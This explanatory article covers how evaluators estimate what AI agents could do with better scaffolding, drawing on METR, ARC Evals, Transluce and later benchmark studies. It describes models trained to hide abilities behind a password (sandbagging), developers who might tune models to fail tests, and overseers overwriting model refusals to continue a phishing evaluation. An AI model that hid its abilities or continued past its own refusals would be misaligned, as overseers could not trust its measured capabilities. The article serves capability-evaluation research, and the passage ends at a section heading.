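# Estimating what an AI agent could do with better scaffolding or guidance

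## What is a nearby agent, and why estimate what it could do?

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it take actions such as running commands, opening web pages and editing files. Companies, government institutes and outside researchers evaluate agents by setting them tasks and counting how many they complete. The count describes only one combination of model, program and instructions. Readers of an evaluation often need to know more, because anyone with access to the model can put it inside a different program, write better instructions or add a tool that the testers left out. A nearby agent is one that uses the same model with a modest change to the software, tools or guidance around it. Nobody can build and test every variant, so researchers try to estimate what nearby agents could do from the runs of existing agents.

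### An agent at a command line

InterCode is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) of security puzzles in which an agent has to recover a hidden string of text. In Task 7, the agent must download a program from a link in a text file and run it. The research organisation Transluce gave this task to GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI.

On its own, GPT-4o takes in text and produces text, and can't download anything. The scaffold, which some sources call a harness, is the software that supplies its prompt, tools, memory and control loop. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) describes a simple one. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the goal and the available types of action. The model generates reasoning about what to do next, then an action, such as a shell command. The scaffold executes the action on a virtual machine,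 adds the action and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer or the attempt meets a stopping condition, such as the agent repeating the same command.

In Task 7, the key command was wget, which fetches a file from the internet. It failed because the agent's sealed-off container had no internet connection, and the agent never solved the task. One such attempt is called a run, and its step-by-step record is a transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. For example, an agent may end a run by saying it has booked a flight, but the score should depend on whether the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic also notes that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and the scaffold together.

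*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, expresses the same idea in symbols. A scaffold $h$ consists of three procedures. $C_h$ selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model sees, $U_h$ handles the model's actions and prepares the next turn, and $T_h$ decides when the run ends. An agent is a pair $(m, h)$, where $m$ is a model and $h$ is a scaffold, and a scorer gives each of its runs a number between 0 and 1.

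When Transluce turned on the internet connection, the agent solved Task 7 reliably, with the same model and puzzle as before. Anyone who had concluded from the earlier failure that GPT-4o could not fetch and run a program would have been wrong about an agent that differed by only one setting.

Elicitation means bringing out an ability that a model has but does not show in a plain test. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, a scaffold that guides the model through repeated refinement, and groups of model copies that criticise each other's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the compute would have. The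 elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it would reach with more elicitation.

### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "nearby agents" comes from *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Docent is Transluce's tool for analysing transcripts. It uses language models to summarise, search and cluster them, and it lets a user edit a run and restart it. Meng and colleagues wrote that people who use evaluations often care about what agents with "slightly better scaffolding or guidance" could do, as well as about the individual agent being tested. A full analysis should therefore explain why the agent succeeded or failed, how far it was from the goal, and what range of competencies it displayed.

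A pass rate doesn't show any of this. In a 2023 study by Kinniment and colleagues, an agent built on GPT-4 had to obtain a consenting student's Harvard password with a phishing email. Over more than a hundred actions, it researched a different person with the same name, made a completely unconvincing copy of the Harvard login page, and got stuck on a web-hosting site, where it kept clicking the wrong element. Neither this agent nor the one in Task 7 completed its task, but the Task 7 agent needed an internet connection, while the phishing agent would have had to do at least three separate things better, and it's hard to think of a single small change that would have fixed all three.

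Evaluators rarely look this closely because there is so much text to read. A benchmark of 100 tasks with ten runs each produces millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and a person might spend hours reading to find a handful of broken tasks. Docent was a response to this problem, and Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* now lists improving scaffolds first among the tool's uses.

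The worry behind the phrase "nearby agent" is older than the phrase. Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, wanted to know whether language models could support agents that acquire money and computing power, copy themselves to new machines and adapt to obstacles. They combined three models (two versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3) with three scaffolds to make four agents, and gave each agent 12 tasks, ranging from searching a filesystem for a password to fine-tuning a small language model to handle longer texts. The agents solved only the easiest tasks.

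Kinniment and colleagues drew a fairly narrow conclusion from this. They wrote that their results measured four specific agents and "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", because someone could train the model further, develop better scaffolds and prompts, or build custom tools to help it use websites and services. They thought improvement through scaffolding was especially plausible, because few people had yet done serious research on it and many of the agents' failures came from repetition or invented facts, which can depend on how the scaffold prompts the model.

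They did make one claim about agents they had not built. They argued that their four agents represented what moderate effort with public techniques could achieve, and that these agents had failed at tasks much easier than replicating in the wild. They concluded that casual users who could not fine-tune the models were highly unlikely to get close. This is already an estimate about nearby agents. It depends on the gap between what the four agents could do and what replicating in the wild would require, and a failure like the one in Task 7 could not have supported it.

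One comparison in the study shows why Kinniment and colleagues would not go further. They tested both an early version of GPT-4 and the public one, which OpenAI had trained further to make it more helpful and less harmful. The public version completed three more of the 12 tasks, although the extra training was not aimed at any of them. The scores could also be too high, because ARC Evals had developed its scaffolds on tasks that partly overlapped with the test. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but doubted that the effect was large.

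### Why measure an ability that the tested agent did not show?

In March 2024 the same team (ARC Evals, by then renamed METR) published guidelines for eliciting a model's abilities before judging its risk. The guidelines give three reasons for measuring what the model could do with small improvements, such as better scaffolding or guidance, as well as what it does now.

One reason to estimate what a nearby agent could do is that people may modify the model. The developer's employees can fine-tune it, and so can others if the company releases the weights (the numbers that training produces) or a thief copies them. A second reason applies even when the weights are secure. A widely deployed model has many users, who will try many different approaches, and evaluators can't easily set an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools might achieve. A third reason is that an outside evaluator may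 not be able to trust the developer, who could tune a model to fail the specific tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. An evaluator who actively works to bring the ability out makes this harder.

These worries don't require exotic scenarios. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) notes that researchers have repeatedly drawn previously hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. The paper also creates the third case deliberately, training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, to test which elicitation techniques can recover it.

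METR wanted evaluators to estimate the ability a model could reach with "moderate amounts of elicitation effort", not to find the best possible agent. To spare them most of that effort, it had them sort the failures that remain after basic elicitation by how easily more work would fix them. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they don't expect another team to beat their score by much. This declaration is a prediction about nearby agents that could prove false, and METR suggests checking it afterwards by having another team try.

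### The quantity to estimate

Let $S(m, h, c)$ be the average score of model $m$ in scaffold $h$ over a set of tasks, when each run may use an amount $c$ of computing. Instructions and other guidance count as part of $h$. Let $H$ be a stated set of permitted scaffolds, limited to those that a builder could find with a stated amount of effort, and let it include the tested scaffold $h_0$. The quantity of interest is the best score in the set,

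$$\max_{h \in H} S(m, h, c),$$

and the capability range is the span from the tested agent's score up to that best score:

$$\max_{h \in H} S(m, h, c) - S(m, h_0, c).$$

In Transluce's work on InterCode, GPT-4o in its default scaffold solved 68.6% of attempts, over 79 tasks with five runs each. It solved 78% with the internet connection on and a list of missing software packages installed. If $H$ contains only these two set-ups, the capability range is 9.4 percentage points. Adding a third would either widen the range or leave it unchanged, so a reported range means little unless the set-ups in $H$ are listed.

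The definition has to include computing because scaffolds differ so much in how they use it. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared coding scaffolds on the same models and found pass rates at most 8 percentage points apart, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A scaffold with a higher pass rate than another may therefore have a lower one when every agent gets the same amount of computing. The number of attempts also matters. Evaluators write pass@k for the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, this chance is $1 - (1 - p)^k$, so an agent that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at least once in five attempts about 83% of the time. The extra attempts are useful only if there is a way to tell which one succeeded.

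### Which changes keep an agent nearby?

"Nearby" has no meaning until someone lists the permitted changes. Evaluators have varied at least seven kinds of thing.

| What changes | An example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | GPT-4 tried to use a file-summarising command on a web address, so Kinniment and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions saying that the command does not work on those. |
| Tools | Meng and colleagues installed the software packages that GPT-4o had tried to call and not found. |
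| Memory | One 2023 scaffold dropped the earliest actions when the prompt grew too long; another let the model hand subtasks to copies with an empty history. |
| Control loop | After a fault, either the scaffold or the model decides whether to retry. |
| Token budget | The agent gets more steps, longer reasoning or more attempts. |
| Human guidance | A person edits a step, or suggests where to look. |
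| Further training | OpenAI's additional training of GPT-4 between the early and the public version. |

Several of these sets have unclear boundaries. Meng and colleagues treated a working internet connection in Task 7 as a repair to the scaffold, but *MedicalHarness* holds the tasks and their environments fixed when it swaps scaffolds, and under that rule an agent with a working connection might not belong to the set. Further training changes the model itself, so an evaluator who permits it is using the phrase "the same model" loosely. A set that includes further training is still the right one to consider for someone worried about stolen weights.

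It is harder to decide how much human guidance to allow. In the 2023 study, the models sometimes refused a task. Overseers then replaced a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with one announcing a plan, and the model continued. In the phishing run they did this ten times, for roughly 6% of the agent's actions. The overseers were told not to add anything that might help with the task itself. If they had been free to suggest the next step, the result would have described what a person and a model did together.

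A scaffold can also do the model's work for it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) sets up three levels of help. At the highest level, the scaffold performs every critical step, the model fills in templates, and different models get the same score. At the intermediate level, the scaffold does the mechanical work and leaves the model one decision, whether to retry or skip after a fault. At the lowest level, the model does everything, and differences between models appear. In the extreme case, a scaffold could contain the answer, and any model inside it would pass. A useful set $H$ has to exclude such cases, for example by admitting only changes that a builder could make without seeing the test tasks.

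The right list depends on whose agents we mean. AISI observes that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, how well they know the subject and can judge a model's output, and how much computing they can afford. A hobbyist with a chat window and a well-funded criminal group would build different agents on the same model, so the capability range for one is weak evidence about the range for the other.

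### This agent, a typical one, or the best one

Even with the list settled, a score can be evidence on three questions: what this agent does, what a similar agent would do on average, and what the best similar agent would do. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) criticizes a related confusion, in which people treat the same score as a fact about the model when they compare papers, about the benchmark when they track progress, and about the agent when they decide whether to deploy it.

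*ReCreate* (2026) has figures that show how the answers to these questions differ. It compares five open-source scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on 300 software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. The best scaffold solved 147 problems. Of the 300, 52 were solved by all five scaffolds and 184 by at least one. A company that has chosen one of these scaffolds needs only that scaffold's own score. A typical scaffold in the group did worse than the best, though the three totals alone show only that the average was between 78 and 147. The average also depends on which agents are included, and five strong public scaffolds are not a random sample of what people will build.

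The best similar agent in this set solved 147 problems. The five agents solved 184 between them, but a single agent would have to run all five scaffolds on each problem and recognise the correct solution to match that, using about five times the computing. *ReCreate* treats the 37 extra problems as ones that a better scaffold could recover. Some of them may have been solved by luck, because five runs of a single scaffold would also solve more problems between them than any one run does. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, reports that the company AI21 found in more than 200,000 runs that random seeds and the allocation of containers noticeably changed the pass rate, even when the model and scaffold stayed the same. The highest of several noisy scores will therefore tend to overstate how capable that agent is.

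Risk assessment usually depends on what the best agent could do. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues asked that assessments of a planned model consider the most powerful agents anyone might make from it. What the best agent could do is also the hardest of the three questions to answer from transcripts, because that agent may be one that nobody has run.

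## How much do scores change when the model stays the same and the scaffold changes?

The most direct way to learn what similar agents can do is to build several with the same model but different scaffolds, then compare their scores on the same tasks with the same budget. Some researchers who did this could not distinguish the differences in scores from chance. But in one comparison, the same model scored 17.5% with one scaffold and 98% with another.

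### Running a fair comparison

An evaluator first has to choose one exact version of the model and use it throughout, because companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. The evaluator then runs the model with each scaffold on the same tasks, under the same limit on tokens, time or money. Each scaffold needs more than one run per task, because a language model's output is partly random, so the same agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next.

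Suppose scaffold $s$ makes several runs at each of $n$ tasks and solves task $i$ in a fraction $\hat p_{i,s}$ of them. The estimated difference between scaffolds $a$ and $b$ is

$$\hat D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat p_{i,a} - \hat p_{i,b}\right).$$

Subtracting scores task by task removes variation caused by some tasks being harder than others for every scaffold. The evaluator still needs to know how much $\hat D$ could change with different tasks or by chance on repeated runs. A common way to estimate this is the bootstrap, in which a program draws $n$ tasks at random from the original $n$, allowing repeats, recomputes $\hat D$, and does this thousands of times. If 95% of the results lie between 2 and 10 points, the evaluator reports that interval. The program has to keep all runs of a task together in the draw, because three attempts at one question give less information than one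 attempt at each of three questions.

Chance can account for much of the difference between agents' scores. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. For each task, the agent had to decide whether to use a published specialist model, then work out how to run it. They varied the information in the prompt, whether the agent reasoned and kept its reasoning, how firmly the prompt instructed it to check its answer, the time limit, and the size of the language model. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on every task. On the three tasks where the specialist model was the better choice, about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts was between repeated runs of the same configuration. Averaging over a benchmark of several hundred tasks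 would cancel much of this noise, but many comparisons of scaffolds use only about 50 tasks.

### What METR found in 2024

METR published an early comparison in 2024 using 195 tasks from 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs and questions that needed web research. Each run could use up to 500,000 tokens, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution would need. METR had not used any of the tasks while developing its agents.

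METR raised the share of tasks solved by the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from 30% to 38% by improving a simple scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's own format for calling tools, and added tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to pick one. Changing the model had a larger effect, since the raw GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, solved only 5% of the tasks with the original scaffold.

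The last gain of 8 points was not statistically significant. METR gave both scores a margin of 6 points either way. If the two estimates had been independent, the margin on the difference would have been about 8.5 points, which is compatible with anything from no gain to a gain of 16 points. Although the study therefore doesn't show that scaffolding does little, it shows that METR's scaffolding work raised the score much less than OpenAI's training did. That training raised the score by about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

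METR took this as tentative evidence that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent, but it also listed reasons for doubt. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so 5% may be too low. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, so someone with the weights might have done better. It had also kept some task families only after seeing that an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo could solve part of them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents of about that strength.

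AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, both public scaffolds, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. ReAct is a loop in which the model reasons, acts, reads the result and repeats. So changing the scaffold could easily lower scores, even though METR had found it hard to raise them.

### Coding scaffolds: small differences in success, large ones in cost

Developers have put far more work into scaffolds since then, mostly for programming. Claude Code and Codex are commercial scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI have each tuned for their own models. METR still used two general scaffolds for most of its measurements, and readers suspected that this made its results too low. In February 2026, METR reported a test of this.

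METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent can complete with 50% success, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, a scaffold in which one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate them. It then measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

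A badly installed scaffold could produce the same result, so METR read the transcripts of tasks on which the commercial scaffolds did much worse than its own. In some cases the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and METR corrected those scores. METR describes this check only for tasks where the commercial scaffolds had done badly, so any bias from it should have favoured them. METR also worried that Claude Code needed more tokens than ReAct, but raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the time horizon.

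The commercial scaffolds had their own kinds of failure. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended a run by reporting to a nonexistent user and offering to do more work on request. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once wrote a four-step plan, noticed at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of another task, which limited the number of queries to a function, it used most of its queries in a script that did not print the results. METR thought that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, could make these scaffolds moderately better. It also thought that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 it had not used, would plausibly work better in Codex. The finding covers only the two scaffolds as METR installed them, and someone who spent more time adjusting either one might get better results.

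*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how updates to a single scaffold affect scores. The study ran the same Qwen model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding scaffold from Alibaba. The tasks were 50 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per bug and a ten-minute limit. On average the agents fixed 30.5% of the bugs. The best release fixed 39% and the worst 23%, with no significant trend from older to newer releases. Tokens used per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest.

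Luck may explain more of the variation in scores between releases than Ben Sghaier and colleagues suggest. They argue that the variation reflects real changes in the software, because the two runs of each task agreed 87.7% of the time. But if an agent solves a task with probability $p$, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so a disagreement rate of 12.3% means that $p(1-p)$ averages about 0.06. With 50 tasks and two runs of each, the standard deviation from luck alone is then about 2.5 points for a single score and about 3.5 points for the difference between two releases. The rise from 26% to 33% at version 0.3.0 was two standard deviations, and one or two jumps this large should appear among 34 successive updates even if no update has any effect.

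The changes in token use are easier to believe. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after version 0.1.4 and fixed the same share of bugs, but used 52% more tokens. The new release had two large changes that affected the agent's behaviour: a rewrite of the search tools and a new way of presenting tool output to the model. Vats and Golev's comparison showed the same pattern across three scaffolds, though their sample was also small (50 command-line tasks and two models).

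### GAIA: gaps of up to 28 points

GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. Starace published the hypotheses and plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis after seeing the results. The first scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. In the second, the model played three roles, planning the work, carrying it out and reviewing it. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then executed it from a fresh prompt.

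The largest gap was on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% in the three-role scaffold and 56% in ReAct. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points between its best and worst scaffolds on those questions, and by 4 on the easier ones. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the prediction failed because Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model, had the largest gap.

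The 28-point gap leaves out attempts that crashed because Anthropic's software library couldn't read an error code from Anthropic's own service. When Starace counted those attempts as failures, the gap for Opus was 14 points. That is probably too low, because the crashes mostly affected the two structured scaffolds. But the crashes involved a tool for fetching web pages, so 28 is too high if the questions that needed this tool were harder than average.

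The second qualification is that the ReAct scaffold had different tools. It had a web browser where the other two had web search, and it had no text editor. Starace says that comparisons with ReAct therefore measure the control loop and the tools together. The tools may matter a great deal, since his statistical model estimates that the two structured scaffolds, which had identical tools, had almost the same advantage over ReAct for Opus. The gap is real for someone estimating what a nearby agent could do, whichever change caused it, but someone deciding what to build can't tell from it whether Opus needed a planner or a search tool.

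Some scores still differed between the two scaffolds with identical tools. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 86.0% when it wrote the whole plan first and 75.2% in the three-role scaffold. Starace ran every model with extended reasoning switched off to control costs. A scaffold that makes the model plan may help most when the model isn't already planning in its extended reasoning, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

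### ARC-AGI-3: two settings and a much larger gap

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small visual games whose rules the agent must discover by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people needed. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's newest model.

The lower score came from the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every company's models. With this harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a conversation that has grown too long. The two headline scores used different levels of reasoning effort (a setting for how long the model reasons), so a row-by-row comparison of the harnesses is better.

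| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort the gap is 36 points, and at low effort it is 80. A larger budget can't explain the gap, because the Provider Adapter cost less at every effort level. At maximum effort it cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, the model also did better with no extended reasoning than with a little. One possible explanation, which ARC Prize doesn't discuss, is that a model without hidden reasoning has to think in its visible output, where it can save the result as a note.

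OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so on each turn the model had to work out the game again from a list of its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI changed the two settings so that the scaffold kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion.

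TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. A comparison of the two models should instead use Astra's Standard harness score of 62.7%. The 99.9% figure is the right one for judging what someone could build with Astra, since the adapter's settings are features that OpenAI offers to its customers.

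### Why some gaps are small and others large

Context management, meaning the scaffold's choice of what the model sees at each step, seems to explain the largest gap. It probably matters less for programming, because a coding agent can reopen a file it has forgotten and rerun the tests to see the error messages again. An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness has only its notes to consult. None of these studies tested this explanation by giving and removing memory on both kinds of task, though one came close to comparing the task types directly.

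*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) built an agent on Codex and changed a single instruction. The new version encouraged the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A small script then resumed the same conversation with a reminder of the goal and no other advice. Across four combinations of model and reasoning effort, the average score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of practical command-line tasks, the same edit produced small changes in both directions. The agent had files and a shell on both benchmarks, so outside memory can't explain the difference.

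Rodionov also compared this agent with one designed specifically for ARC-AGI-3, which still scored higher. He then gave his script control over when to reset a game after losing. The agent had already read the rule about resetting, so the change gave it no new information, yet it closed 34% to 60% of the gap between the two agents. He notes that the improved agents also cost more to run. Some of the gains may therefore have come from extra computing.

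Scores also depend on how well the scaffold suits the model. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a task, so they have had little practice working in a scaffold that deletes it. Codex is designed for a person to reply now and then, which may be why GPT-5 kept addressing one. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Starace found a sharper contrast. Writing the whole plan first worked best for Gemini on the harder GAIA questions, but on the easier ones it left Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with 22.6%, 23 points below Haiku's best scaffold. A gain from a scaffold on one model is therefore weak evidence of how the scaffold will affect another.

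Some scaffold changes also barely change what the agent does. Wiedmann and colleagues tried increasingly strict instructions to verify the answer before submitting it. The share of runs in which the agent checked its answer against reference data rose only from 19% to 22%, and scores hardly changed. When they added a tool that scored the agent's current answer, the share roughly tripled and scores rose on every task. The tool used the true solutions, which no ordinary builder would have, so the size of the improvement is little evidence of how much realistic agents would improve. But the results suggest that an evaluator who has tried only new prompts has not tested much of what a scaffold can do.

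Finally, the gap between scaffolds can be small because scores are already near the maximum. With the plain ReAct scaffold, Gemini and GPT-5.5 correctly answered all the harder GAIA questions that had attached documents, so no other scaffold could have scored higher on those questions.

### Counting the tasks that any scaffold solves

These comparisons all use each scaffold's total score. An evaluator can also look at which tasks each scaffold solves, and use the number solved by at least one of them (the size of the union) as an estimate of what a better scaffold could achieve.

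*ReCreate* applied this method to five GPT-4o scaffolds. At least one of them solved 184 of the 300 issues, while the best scaffold alone solved 147, so the paper counts the other 37 as recoverable. The remaining four scaffolds each solved between 102 and 119. *ReCreate* argues from the 37-issue gap that much of what looks like a limit of the model is a limit of the scaffold.

A hypothetical example shows the flaw in this reasoning. Suppose an agent always solves 100 tasks, solves another 100 with probability 0.3 each, and never solves the rest. It solves 130 tasks on average in a single run. If the same agent attempts every task five times, the pass@k formula predicts that it will solve about 83 of the 100 uncertain tasks at least once. The union of the five runs therefore contains about 183 solved tasks, 53 more than the single-run average, even though the scaffold hasn't changed.

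The control is to compare the union of $k$ scaffolds with the union of $k$ runs of one scaffold. If scaffold $s$ solves task $i$ with probability $p_{i,s}$, and the runs are independent, the two expected sizes are

$$U_{\text{different}} = \sum_i \Big[1 - \prod_{s=1}^{k}(1 - p_{i,s})\Big], \qquad U_{\text{same}}(s) = \sum_i \Big[1 - (1 - p_{i,s})^k\Big].$$

Only the amount by which $U_{\text{different}}$ exceeds $U_{\text{same}}$ can count as evidence that different scaffolds solve different tasks. That amount depends on which scaffold the evaluator repeats. If $U_{\text{same}}$ is averaged over all $k$ scaffolds, it can never exceed $U_{\text{different}}$, because the average of several non-negative numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean. The stricter test is to repeat the best scaffold, as a builder with enough compute for five runs could do, and $U_{\text{same}}$ can then exceed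 $U_{\text{different}}$.

The part of *ReCreate* that makes the comparison mentions no repeated runs, and without them its figures can't show whether the 37 extra issues came from differences between the scaffolds or from luck. If the best scaffold always solved 125 of the issues and solved each of another 73 with probability 0.3, it would average about 147 per run. Five runs would together solve about 186, slightly more than the five scaffolds did together. The real probabilities are unknown, so this shows only that luck could account for all 37 extra issues.

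Luck is a much poorer explanation for the differences between the totals. Even if every issue had been close to a coin toss, the difference between two totals out of 300 would have a standard deviation of about 12. The real figure is smaller, because many issues are close to certain successes or certain failures. The best scaffold beat the others by between 28 and 45 issues, so the choice of scaffold very probably did affect how many GPT-4o solved. The union doesn't show whether the weaker scaffolds could solve issues that the best one couldn't.

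### Reporting the best of several scores

Luck also inflates the capability range, which depends on the highest of several noisy scores. The size of the error can be calculated.

If five teams submitted the agent from the invented example under different names, each submission would have a true average of 130. Luck gives each total a standard deviation of about 4.6, and the highest of five such totals is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true average. The winning team would therefore report about 135, although a rerun of its agent would score 130 on average.

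The error grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of tasks and runs. For the 35 releases of Qwen Code, luck alone gave each score a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. If all the releases had been equally good, the best should still have scored about 36% and the worst about 25%. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found 39% and 23%. That range is wider than luck would usually produce, but luck could account for about two thirds of it. They also report that later releases never regained the early peak. This would be expected if the peak was partly luck.

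Small gaps on GAIA have the same problem. Starace measured the gap as the highest of three scores minus the lowest, which can't be negative, so its interval will tend to exclude zero even when the scaffolds are equally good. This weakens his reason for calling GPT-5.5's gap borderline, which is that its interval narrowly excludes zero. If GPT-5.5's runs varied about as much as the Qwen Code runs did, three identical scaffolds would show a gap of about 3 points on the easier questions, where he measured 4. Opus's 28-point gap is far too large to come from variation between runs.

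The usual remedy is to choose the scaffold on one set of data and measure it on another. Reporting the winner's score on new runs of the same tasks removes the effect of lucky runs, but not the advantage of a scaffold that happens to suit those tasks. Held-out tasks, which nobody used when building or choosing the agent, deal with both problems. *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026) describes a system that uses held-out tasks to test changes a model proposes to its own scaffold. Ordinary code, not a language model, checks that each change took effect during the runs. It credits the change only if the improvement passes a paired test at two standard deviations on the held-out tasks. About one useless change in forty would still pass by luck, so a system that tries hundreds of changes needs a stricter threshold or a final measurement on tasks it has never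 used.

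## Can reading failed runs show which failures a better agent would avoid?

Comparing scaffolds takes a lot of work and covers only scaffolds that already exist. An evaluator with a single agent can instead read the agent's failed runs, judge which failures a better scaffold or a little training would have prevented, and raise the score accordingly. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines describe how to do this.

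### METR's procedure

The evaluator needs a development set of tasks for improving the agent and a separate test set for measuring it. The evaluator starts with basic elicitation, which means training the model to follow instructions and use tools, then giving it the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the scaffold should let the model reason before acting, run shell commands, and handle tasks too long for its context window (the amount of text it can read at once). The agent should do basics, such as following a tool's format, at least as well as agents built on older models.

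The evaluator then runs this agent on the development tasks and sorts its failures into three categories. A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on nearly all tasks. For example, a bug in the scaffold may cut off part of the task instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds. A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. A tradeoff failure has a fix that helps on one task but may hurt performance on others. For example, an agent that checks every step until it runs out of tokens would do better on that task with less checking, but checking less might cause mistakes on other tasks.

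On the development tasks, the evaluator fixes every spurious failure and tries to reduce the others by training the model or improving the scaffold. The evaluator can stop after addressing all the major types of failure, or after addressing the five most important and finding that new types keep appearing in their place.

The rules are stricter on the test tasks. Real failures that remain count as failures. For a spurious failure, the evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch the error and continue the run from that point, or count the run as a success. The evaluator can treat tradeoff failures the same way, or try to fix them on the development tasks and leave any that occur in the test uncorrected.

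These treatments can give quite different scores because a rerun has to repeat the whole task, a patched run only has to finish what remains, and a run counted as a success has nothing left to do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a style of testing based on patching, in which evaluators set a few long tasks and let a person step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they want to measure.

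Because the procedure relies heavily on the evaluator's judgement, METR suggests that a third party read the transcripts of the test runs. Every run that counts as a failure should have a summary of what happened and why. The reviewer also checks that the evaluator had an acceptable reason for leaving it as a failure, for example that it was a real failure the evaluator had tried unsuccessfully to fix on the development tasks. METR also suggests testing the procedure on a password-locked model, like those in *The Elicitation Game*. Ideally, the lock would make no difference to the final score.

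The guidelines make it easier to raise a score than to lower one. An evaluator may rerun a suspicious success only if there is a clear bug, or if people who repeat the task find it much easier than before. If excluding and rerunning runs lowers the score significantly, METR treats this as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation. This makes sense when the main danger is a developer who wants a dangerous model to look weak, but it means the corrected score will tend to be too high.

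### How to recognise a spurious failure

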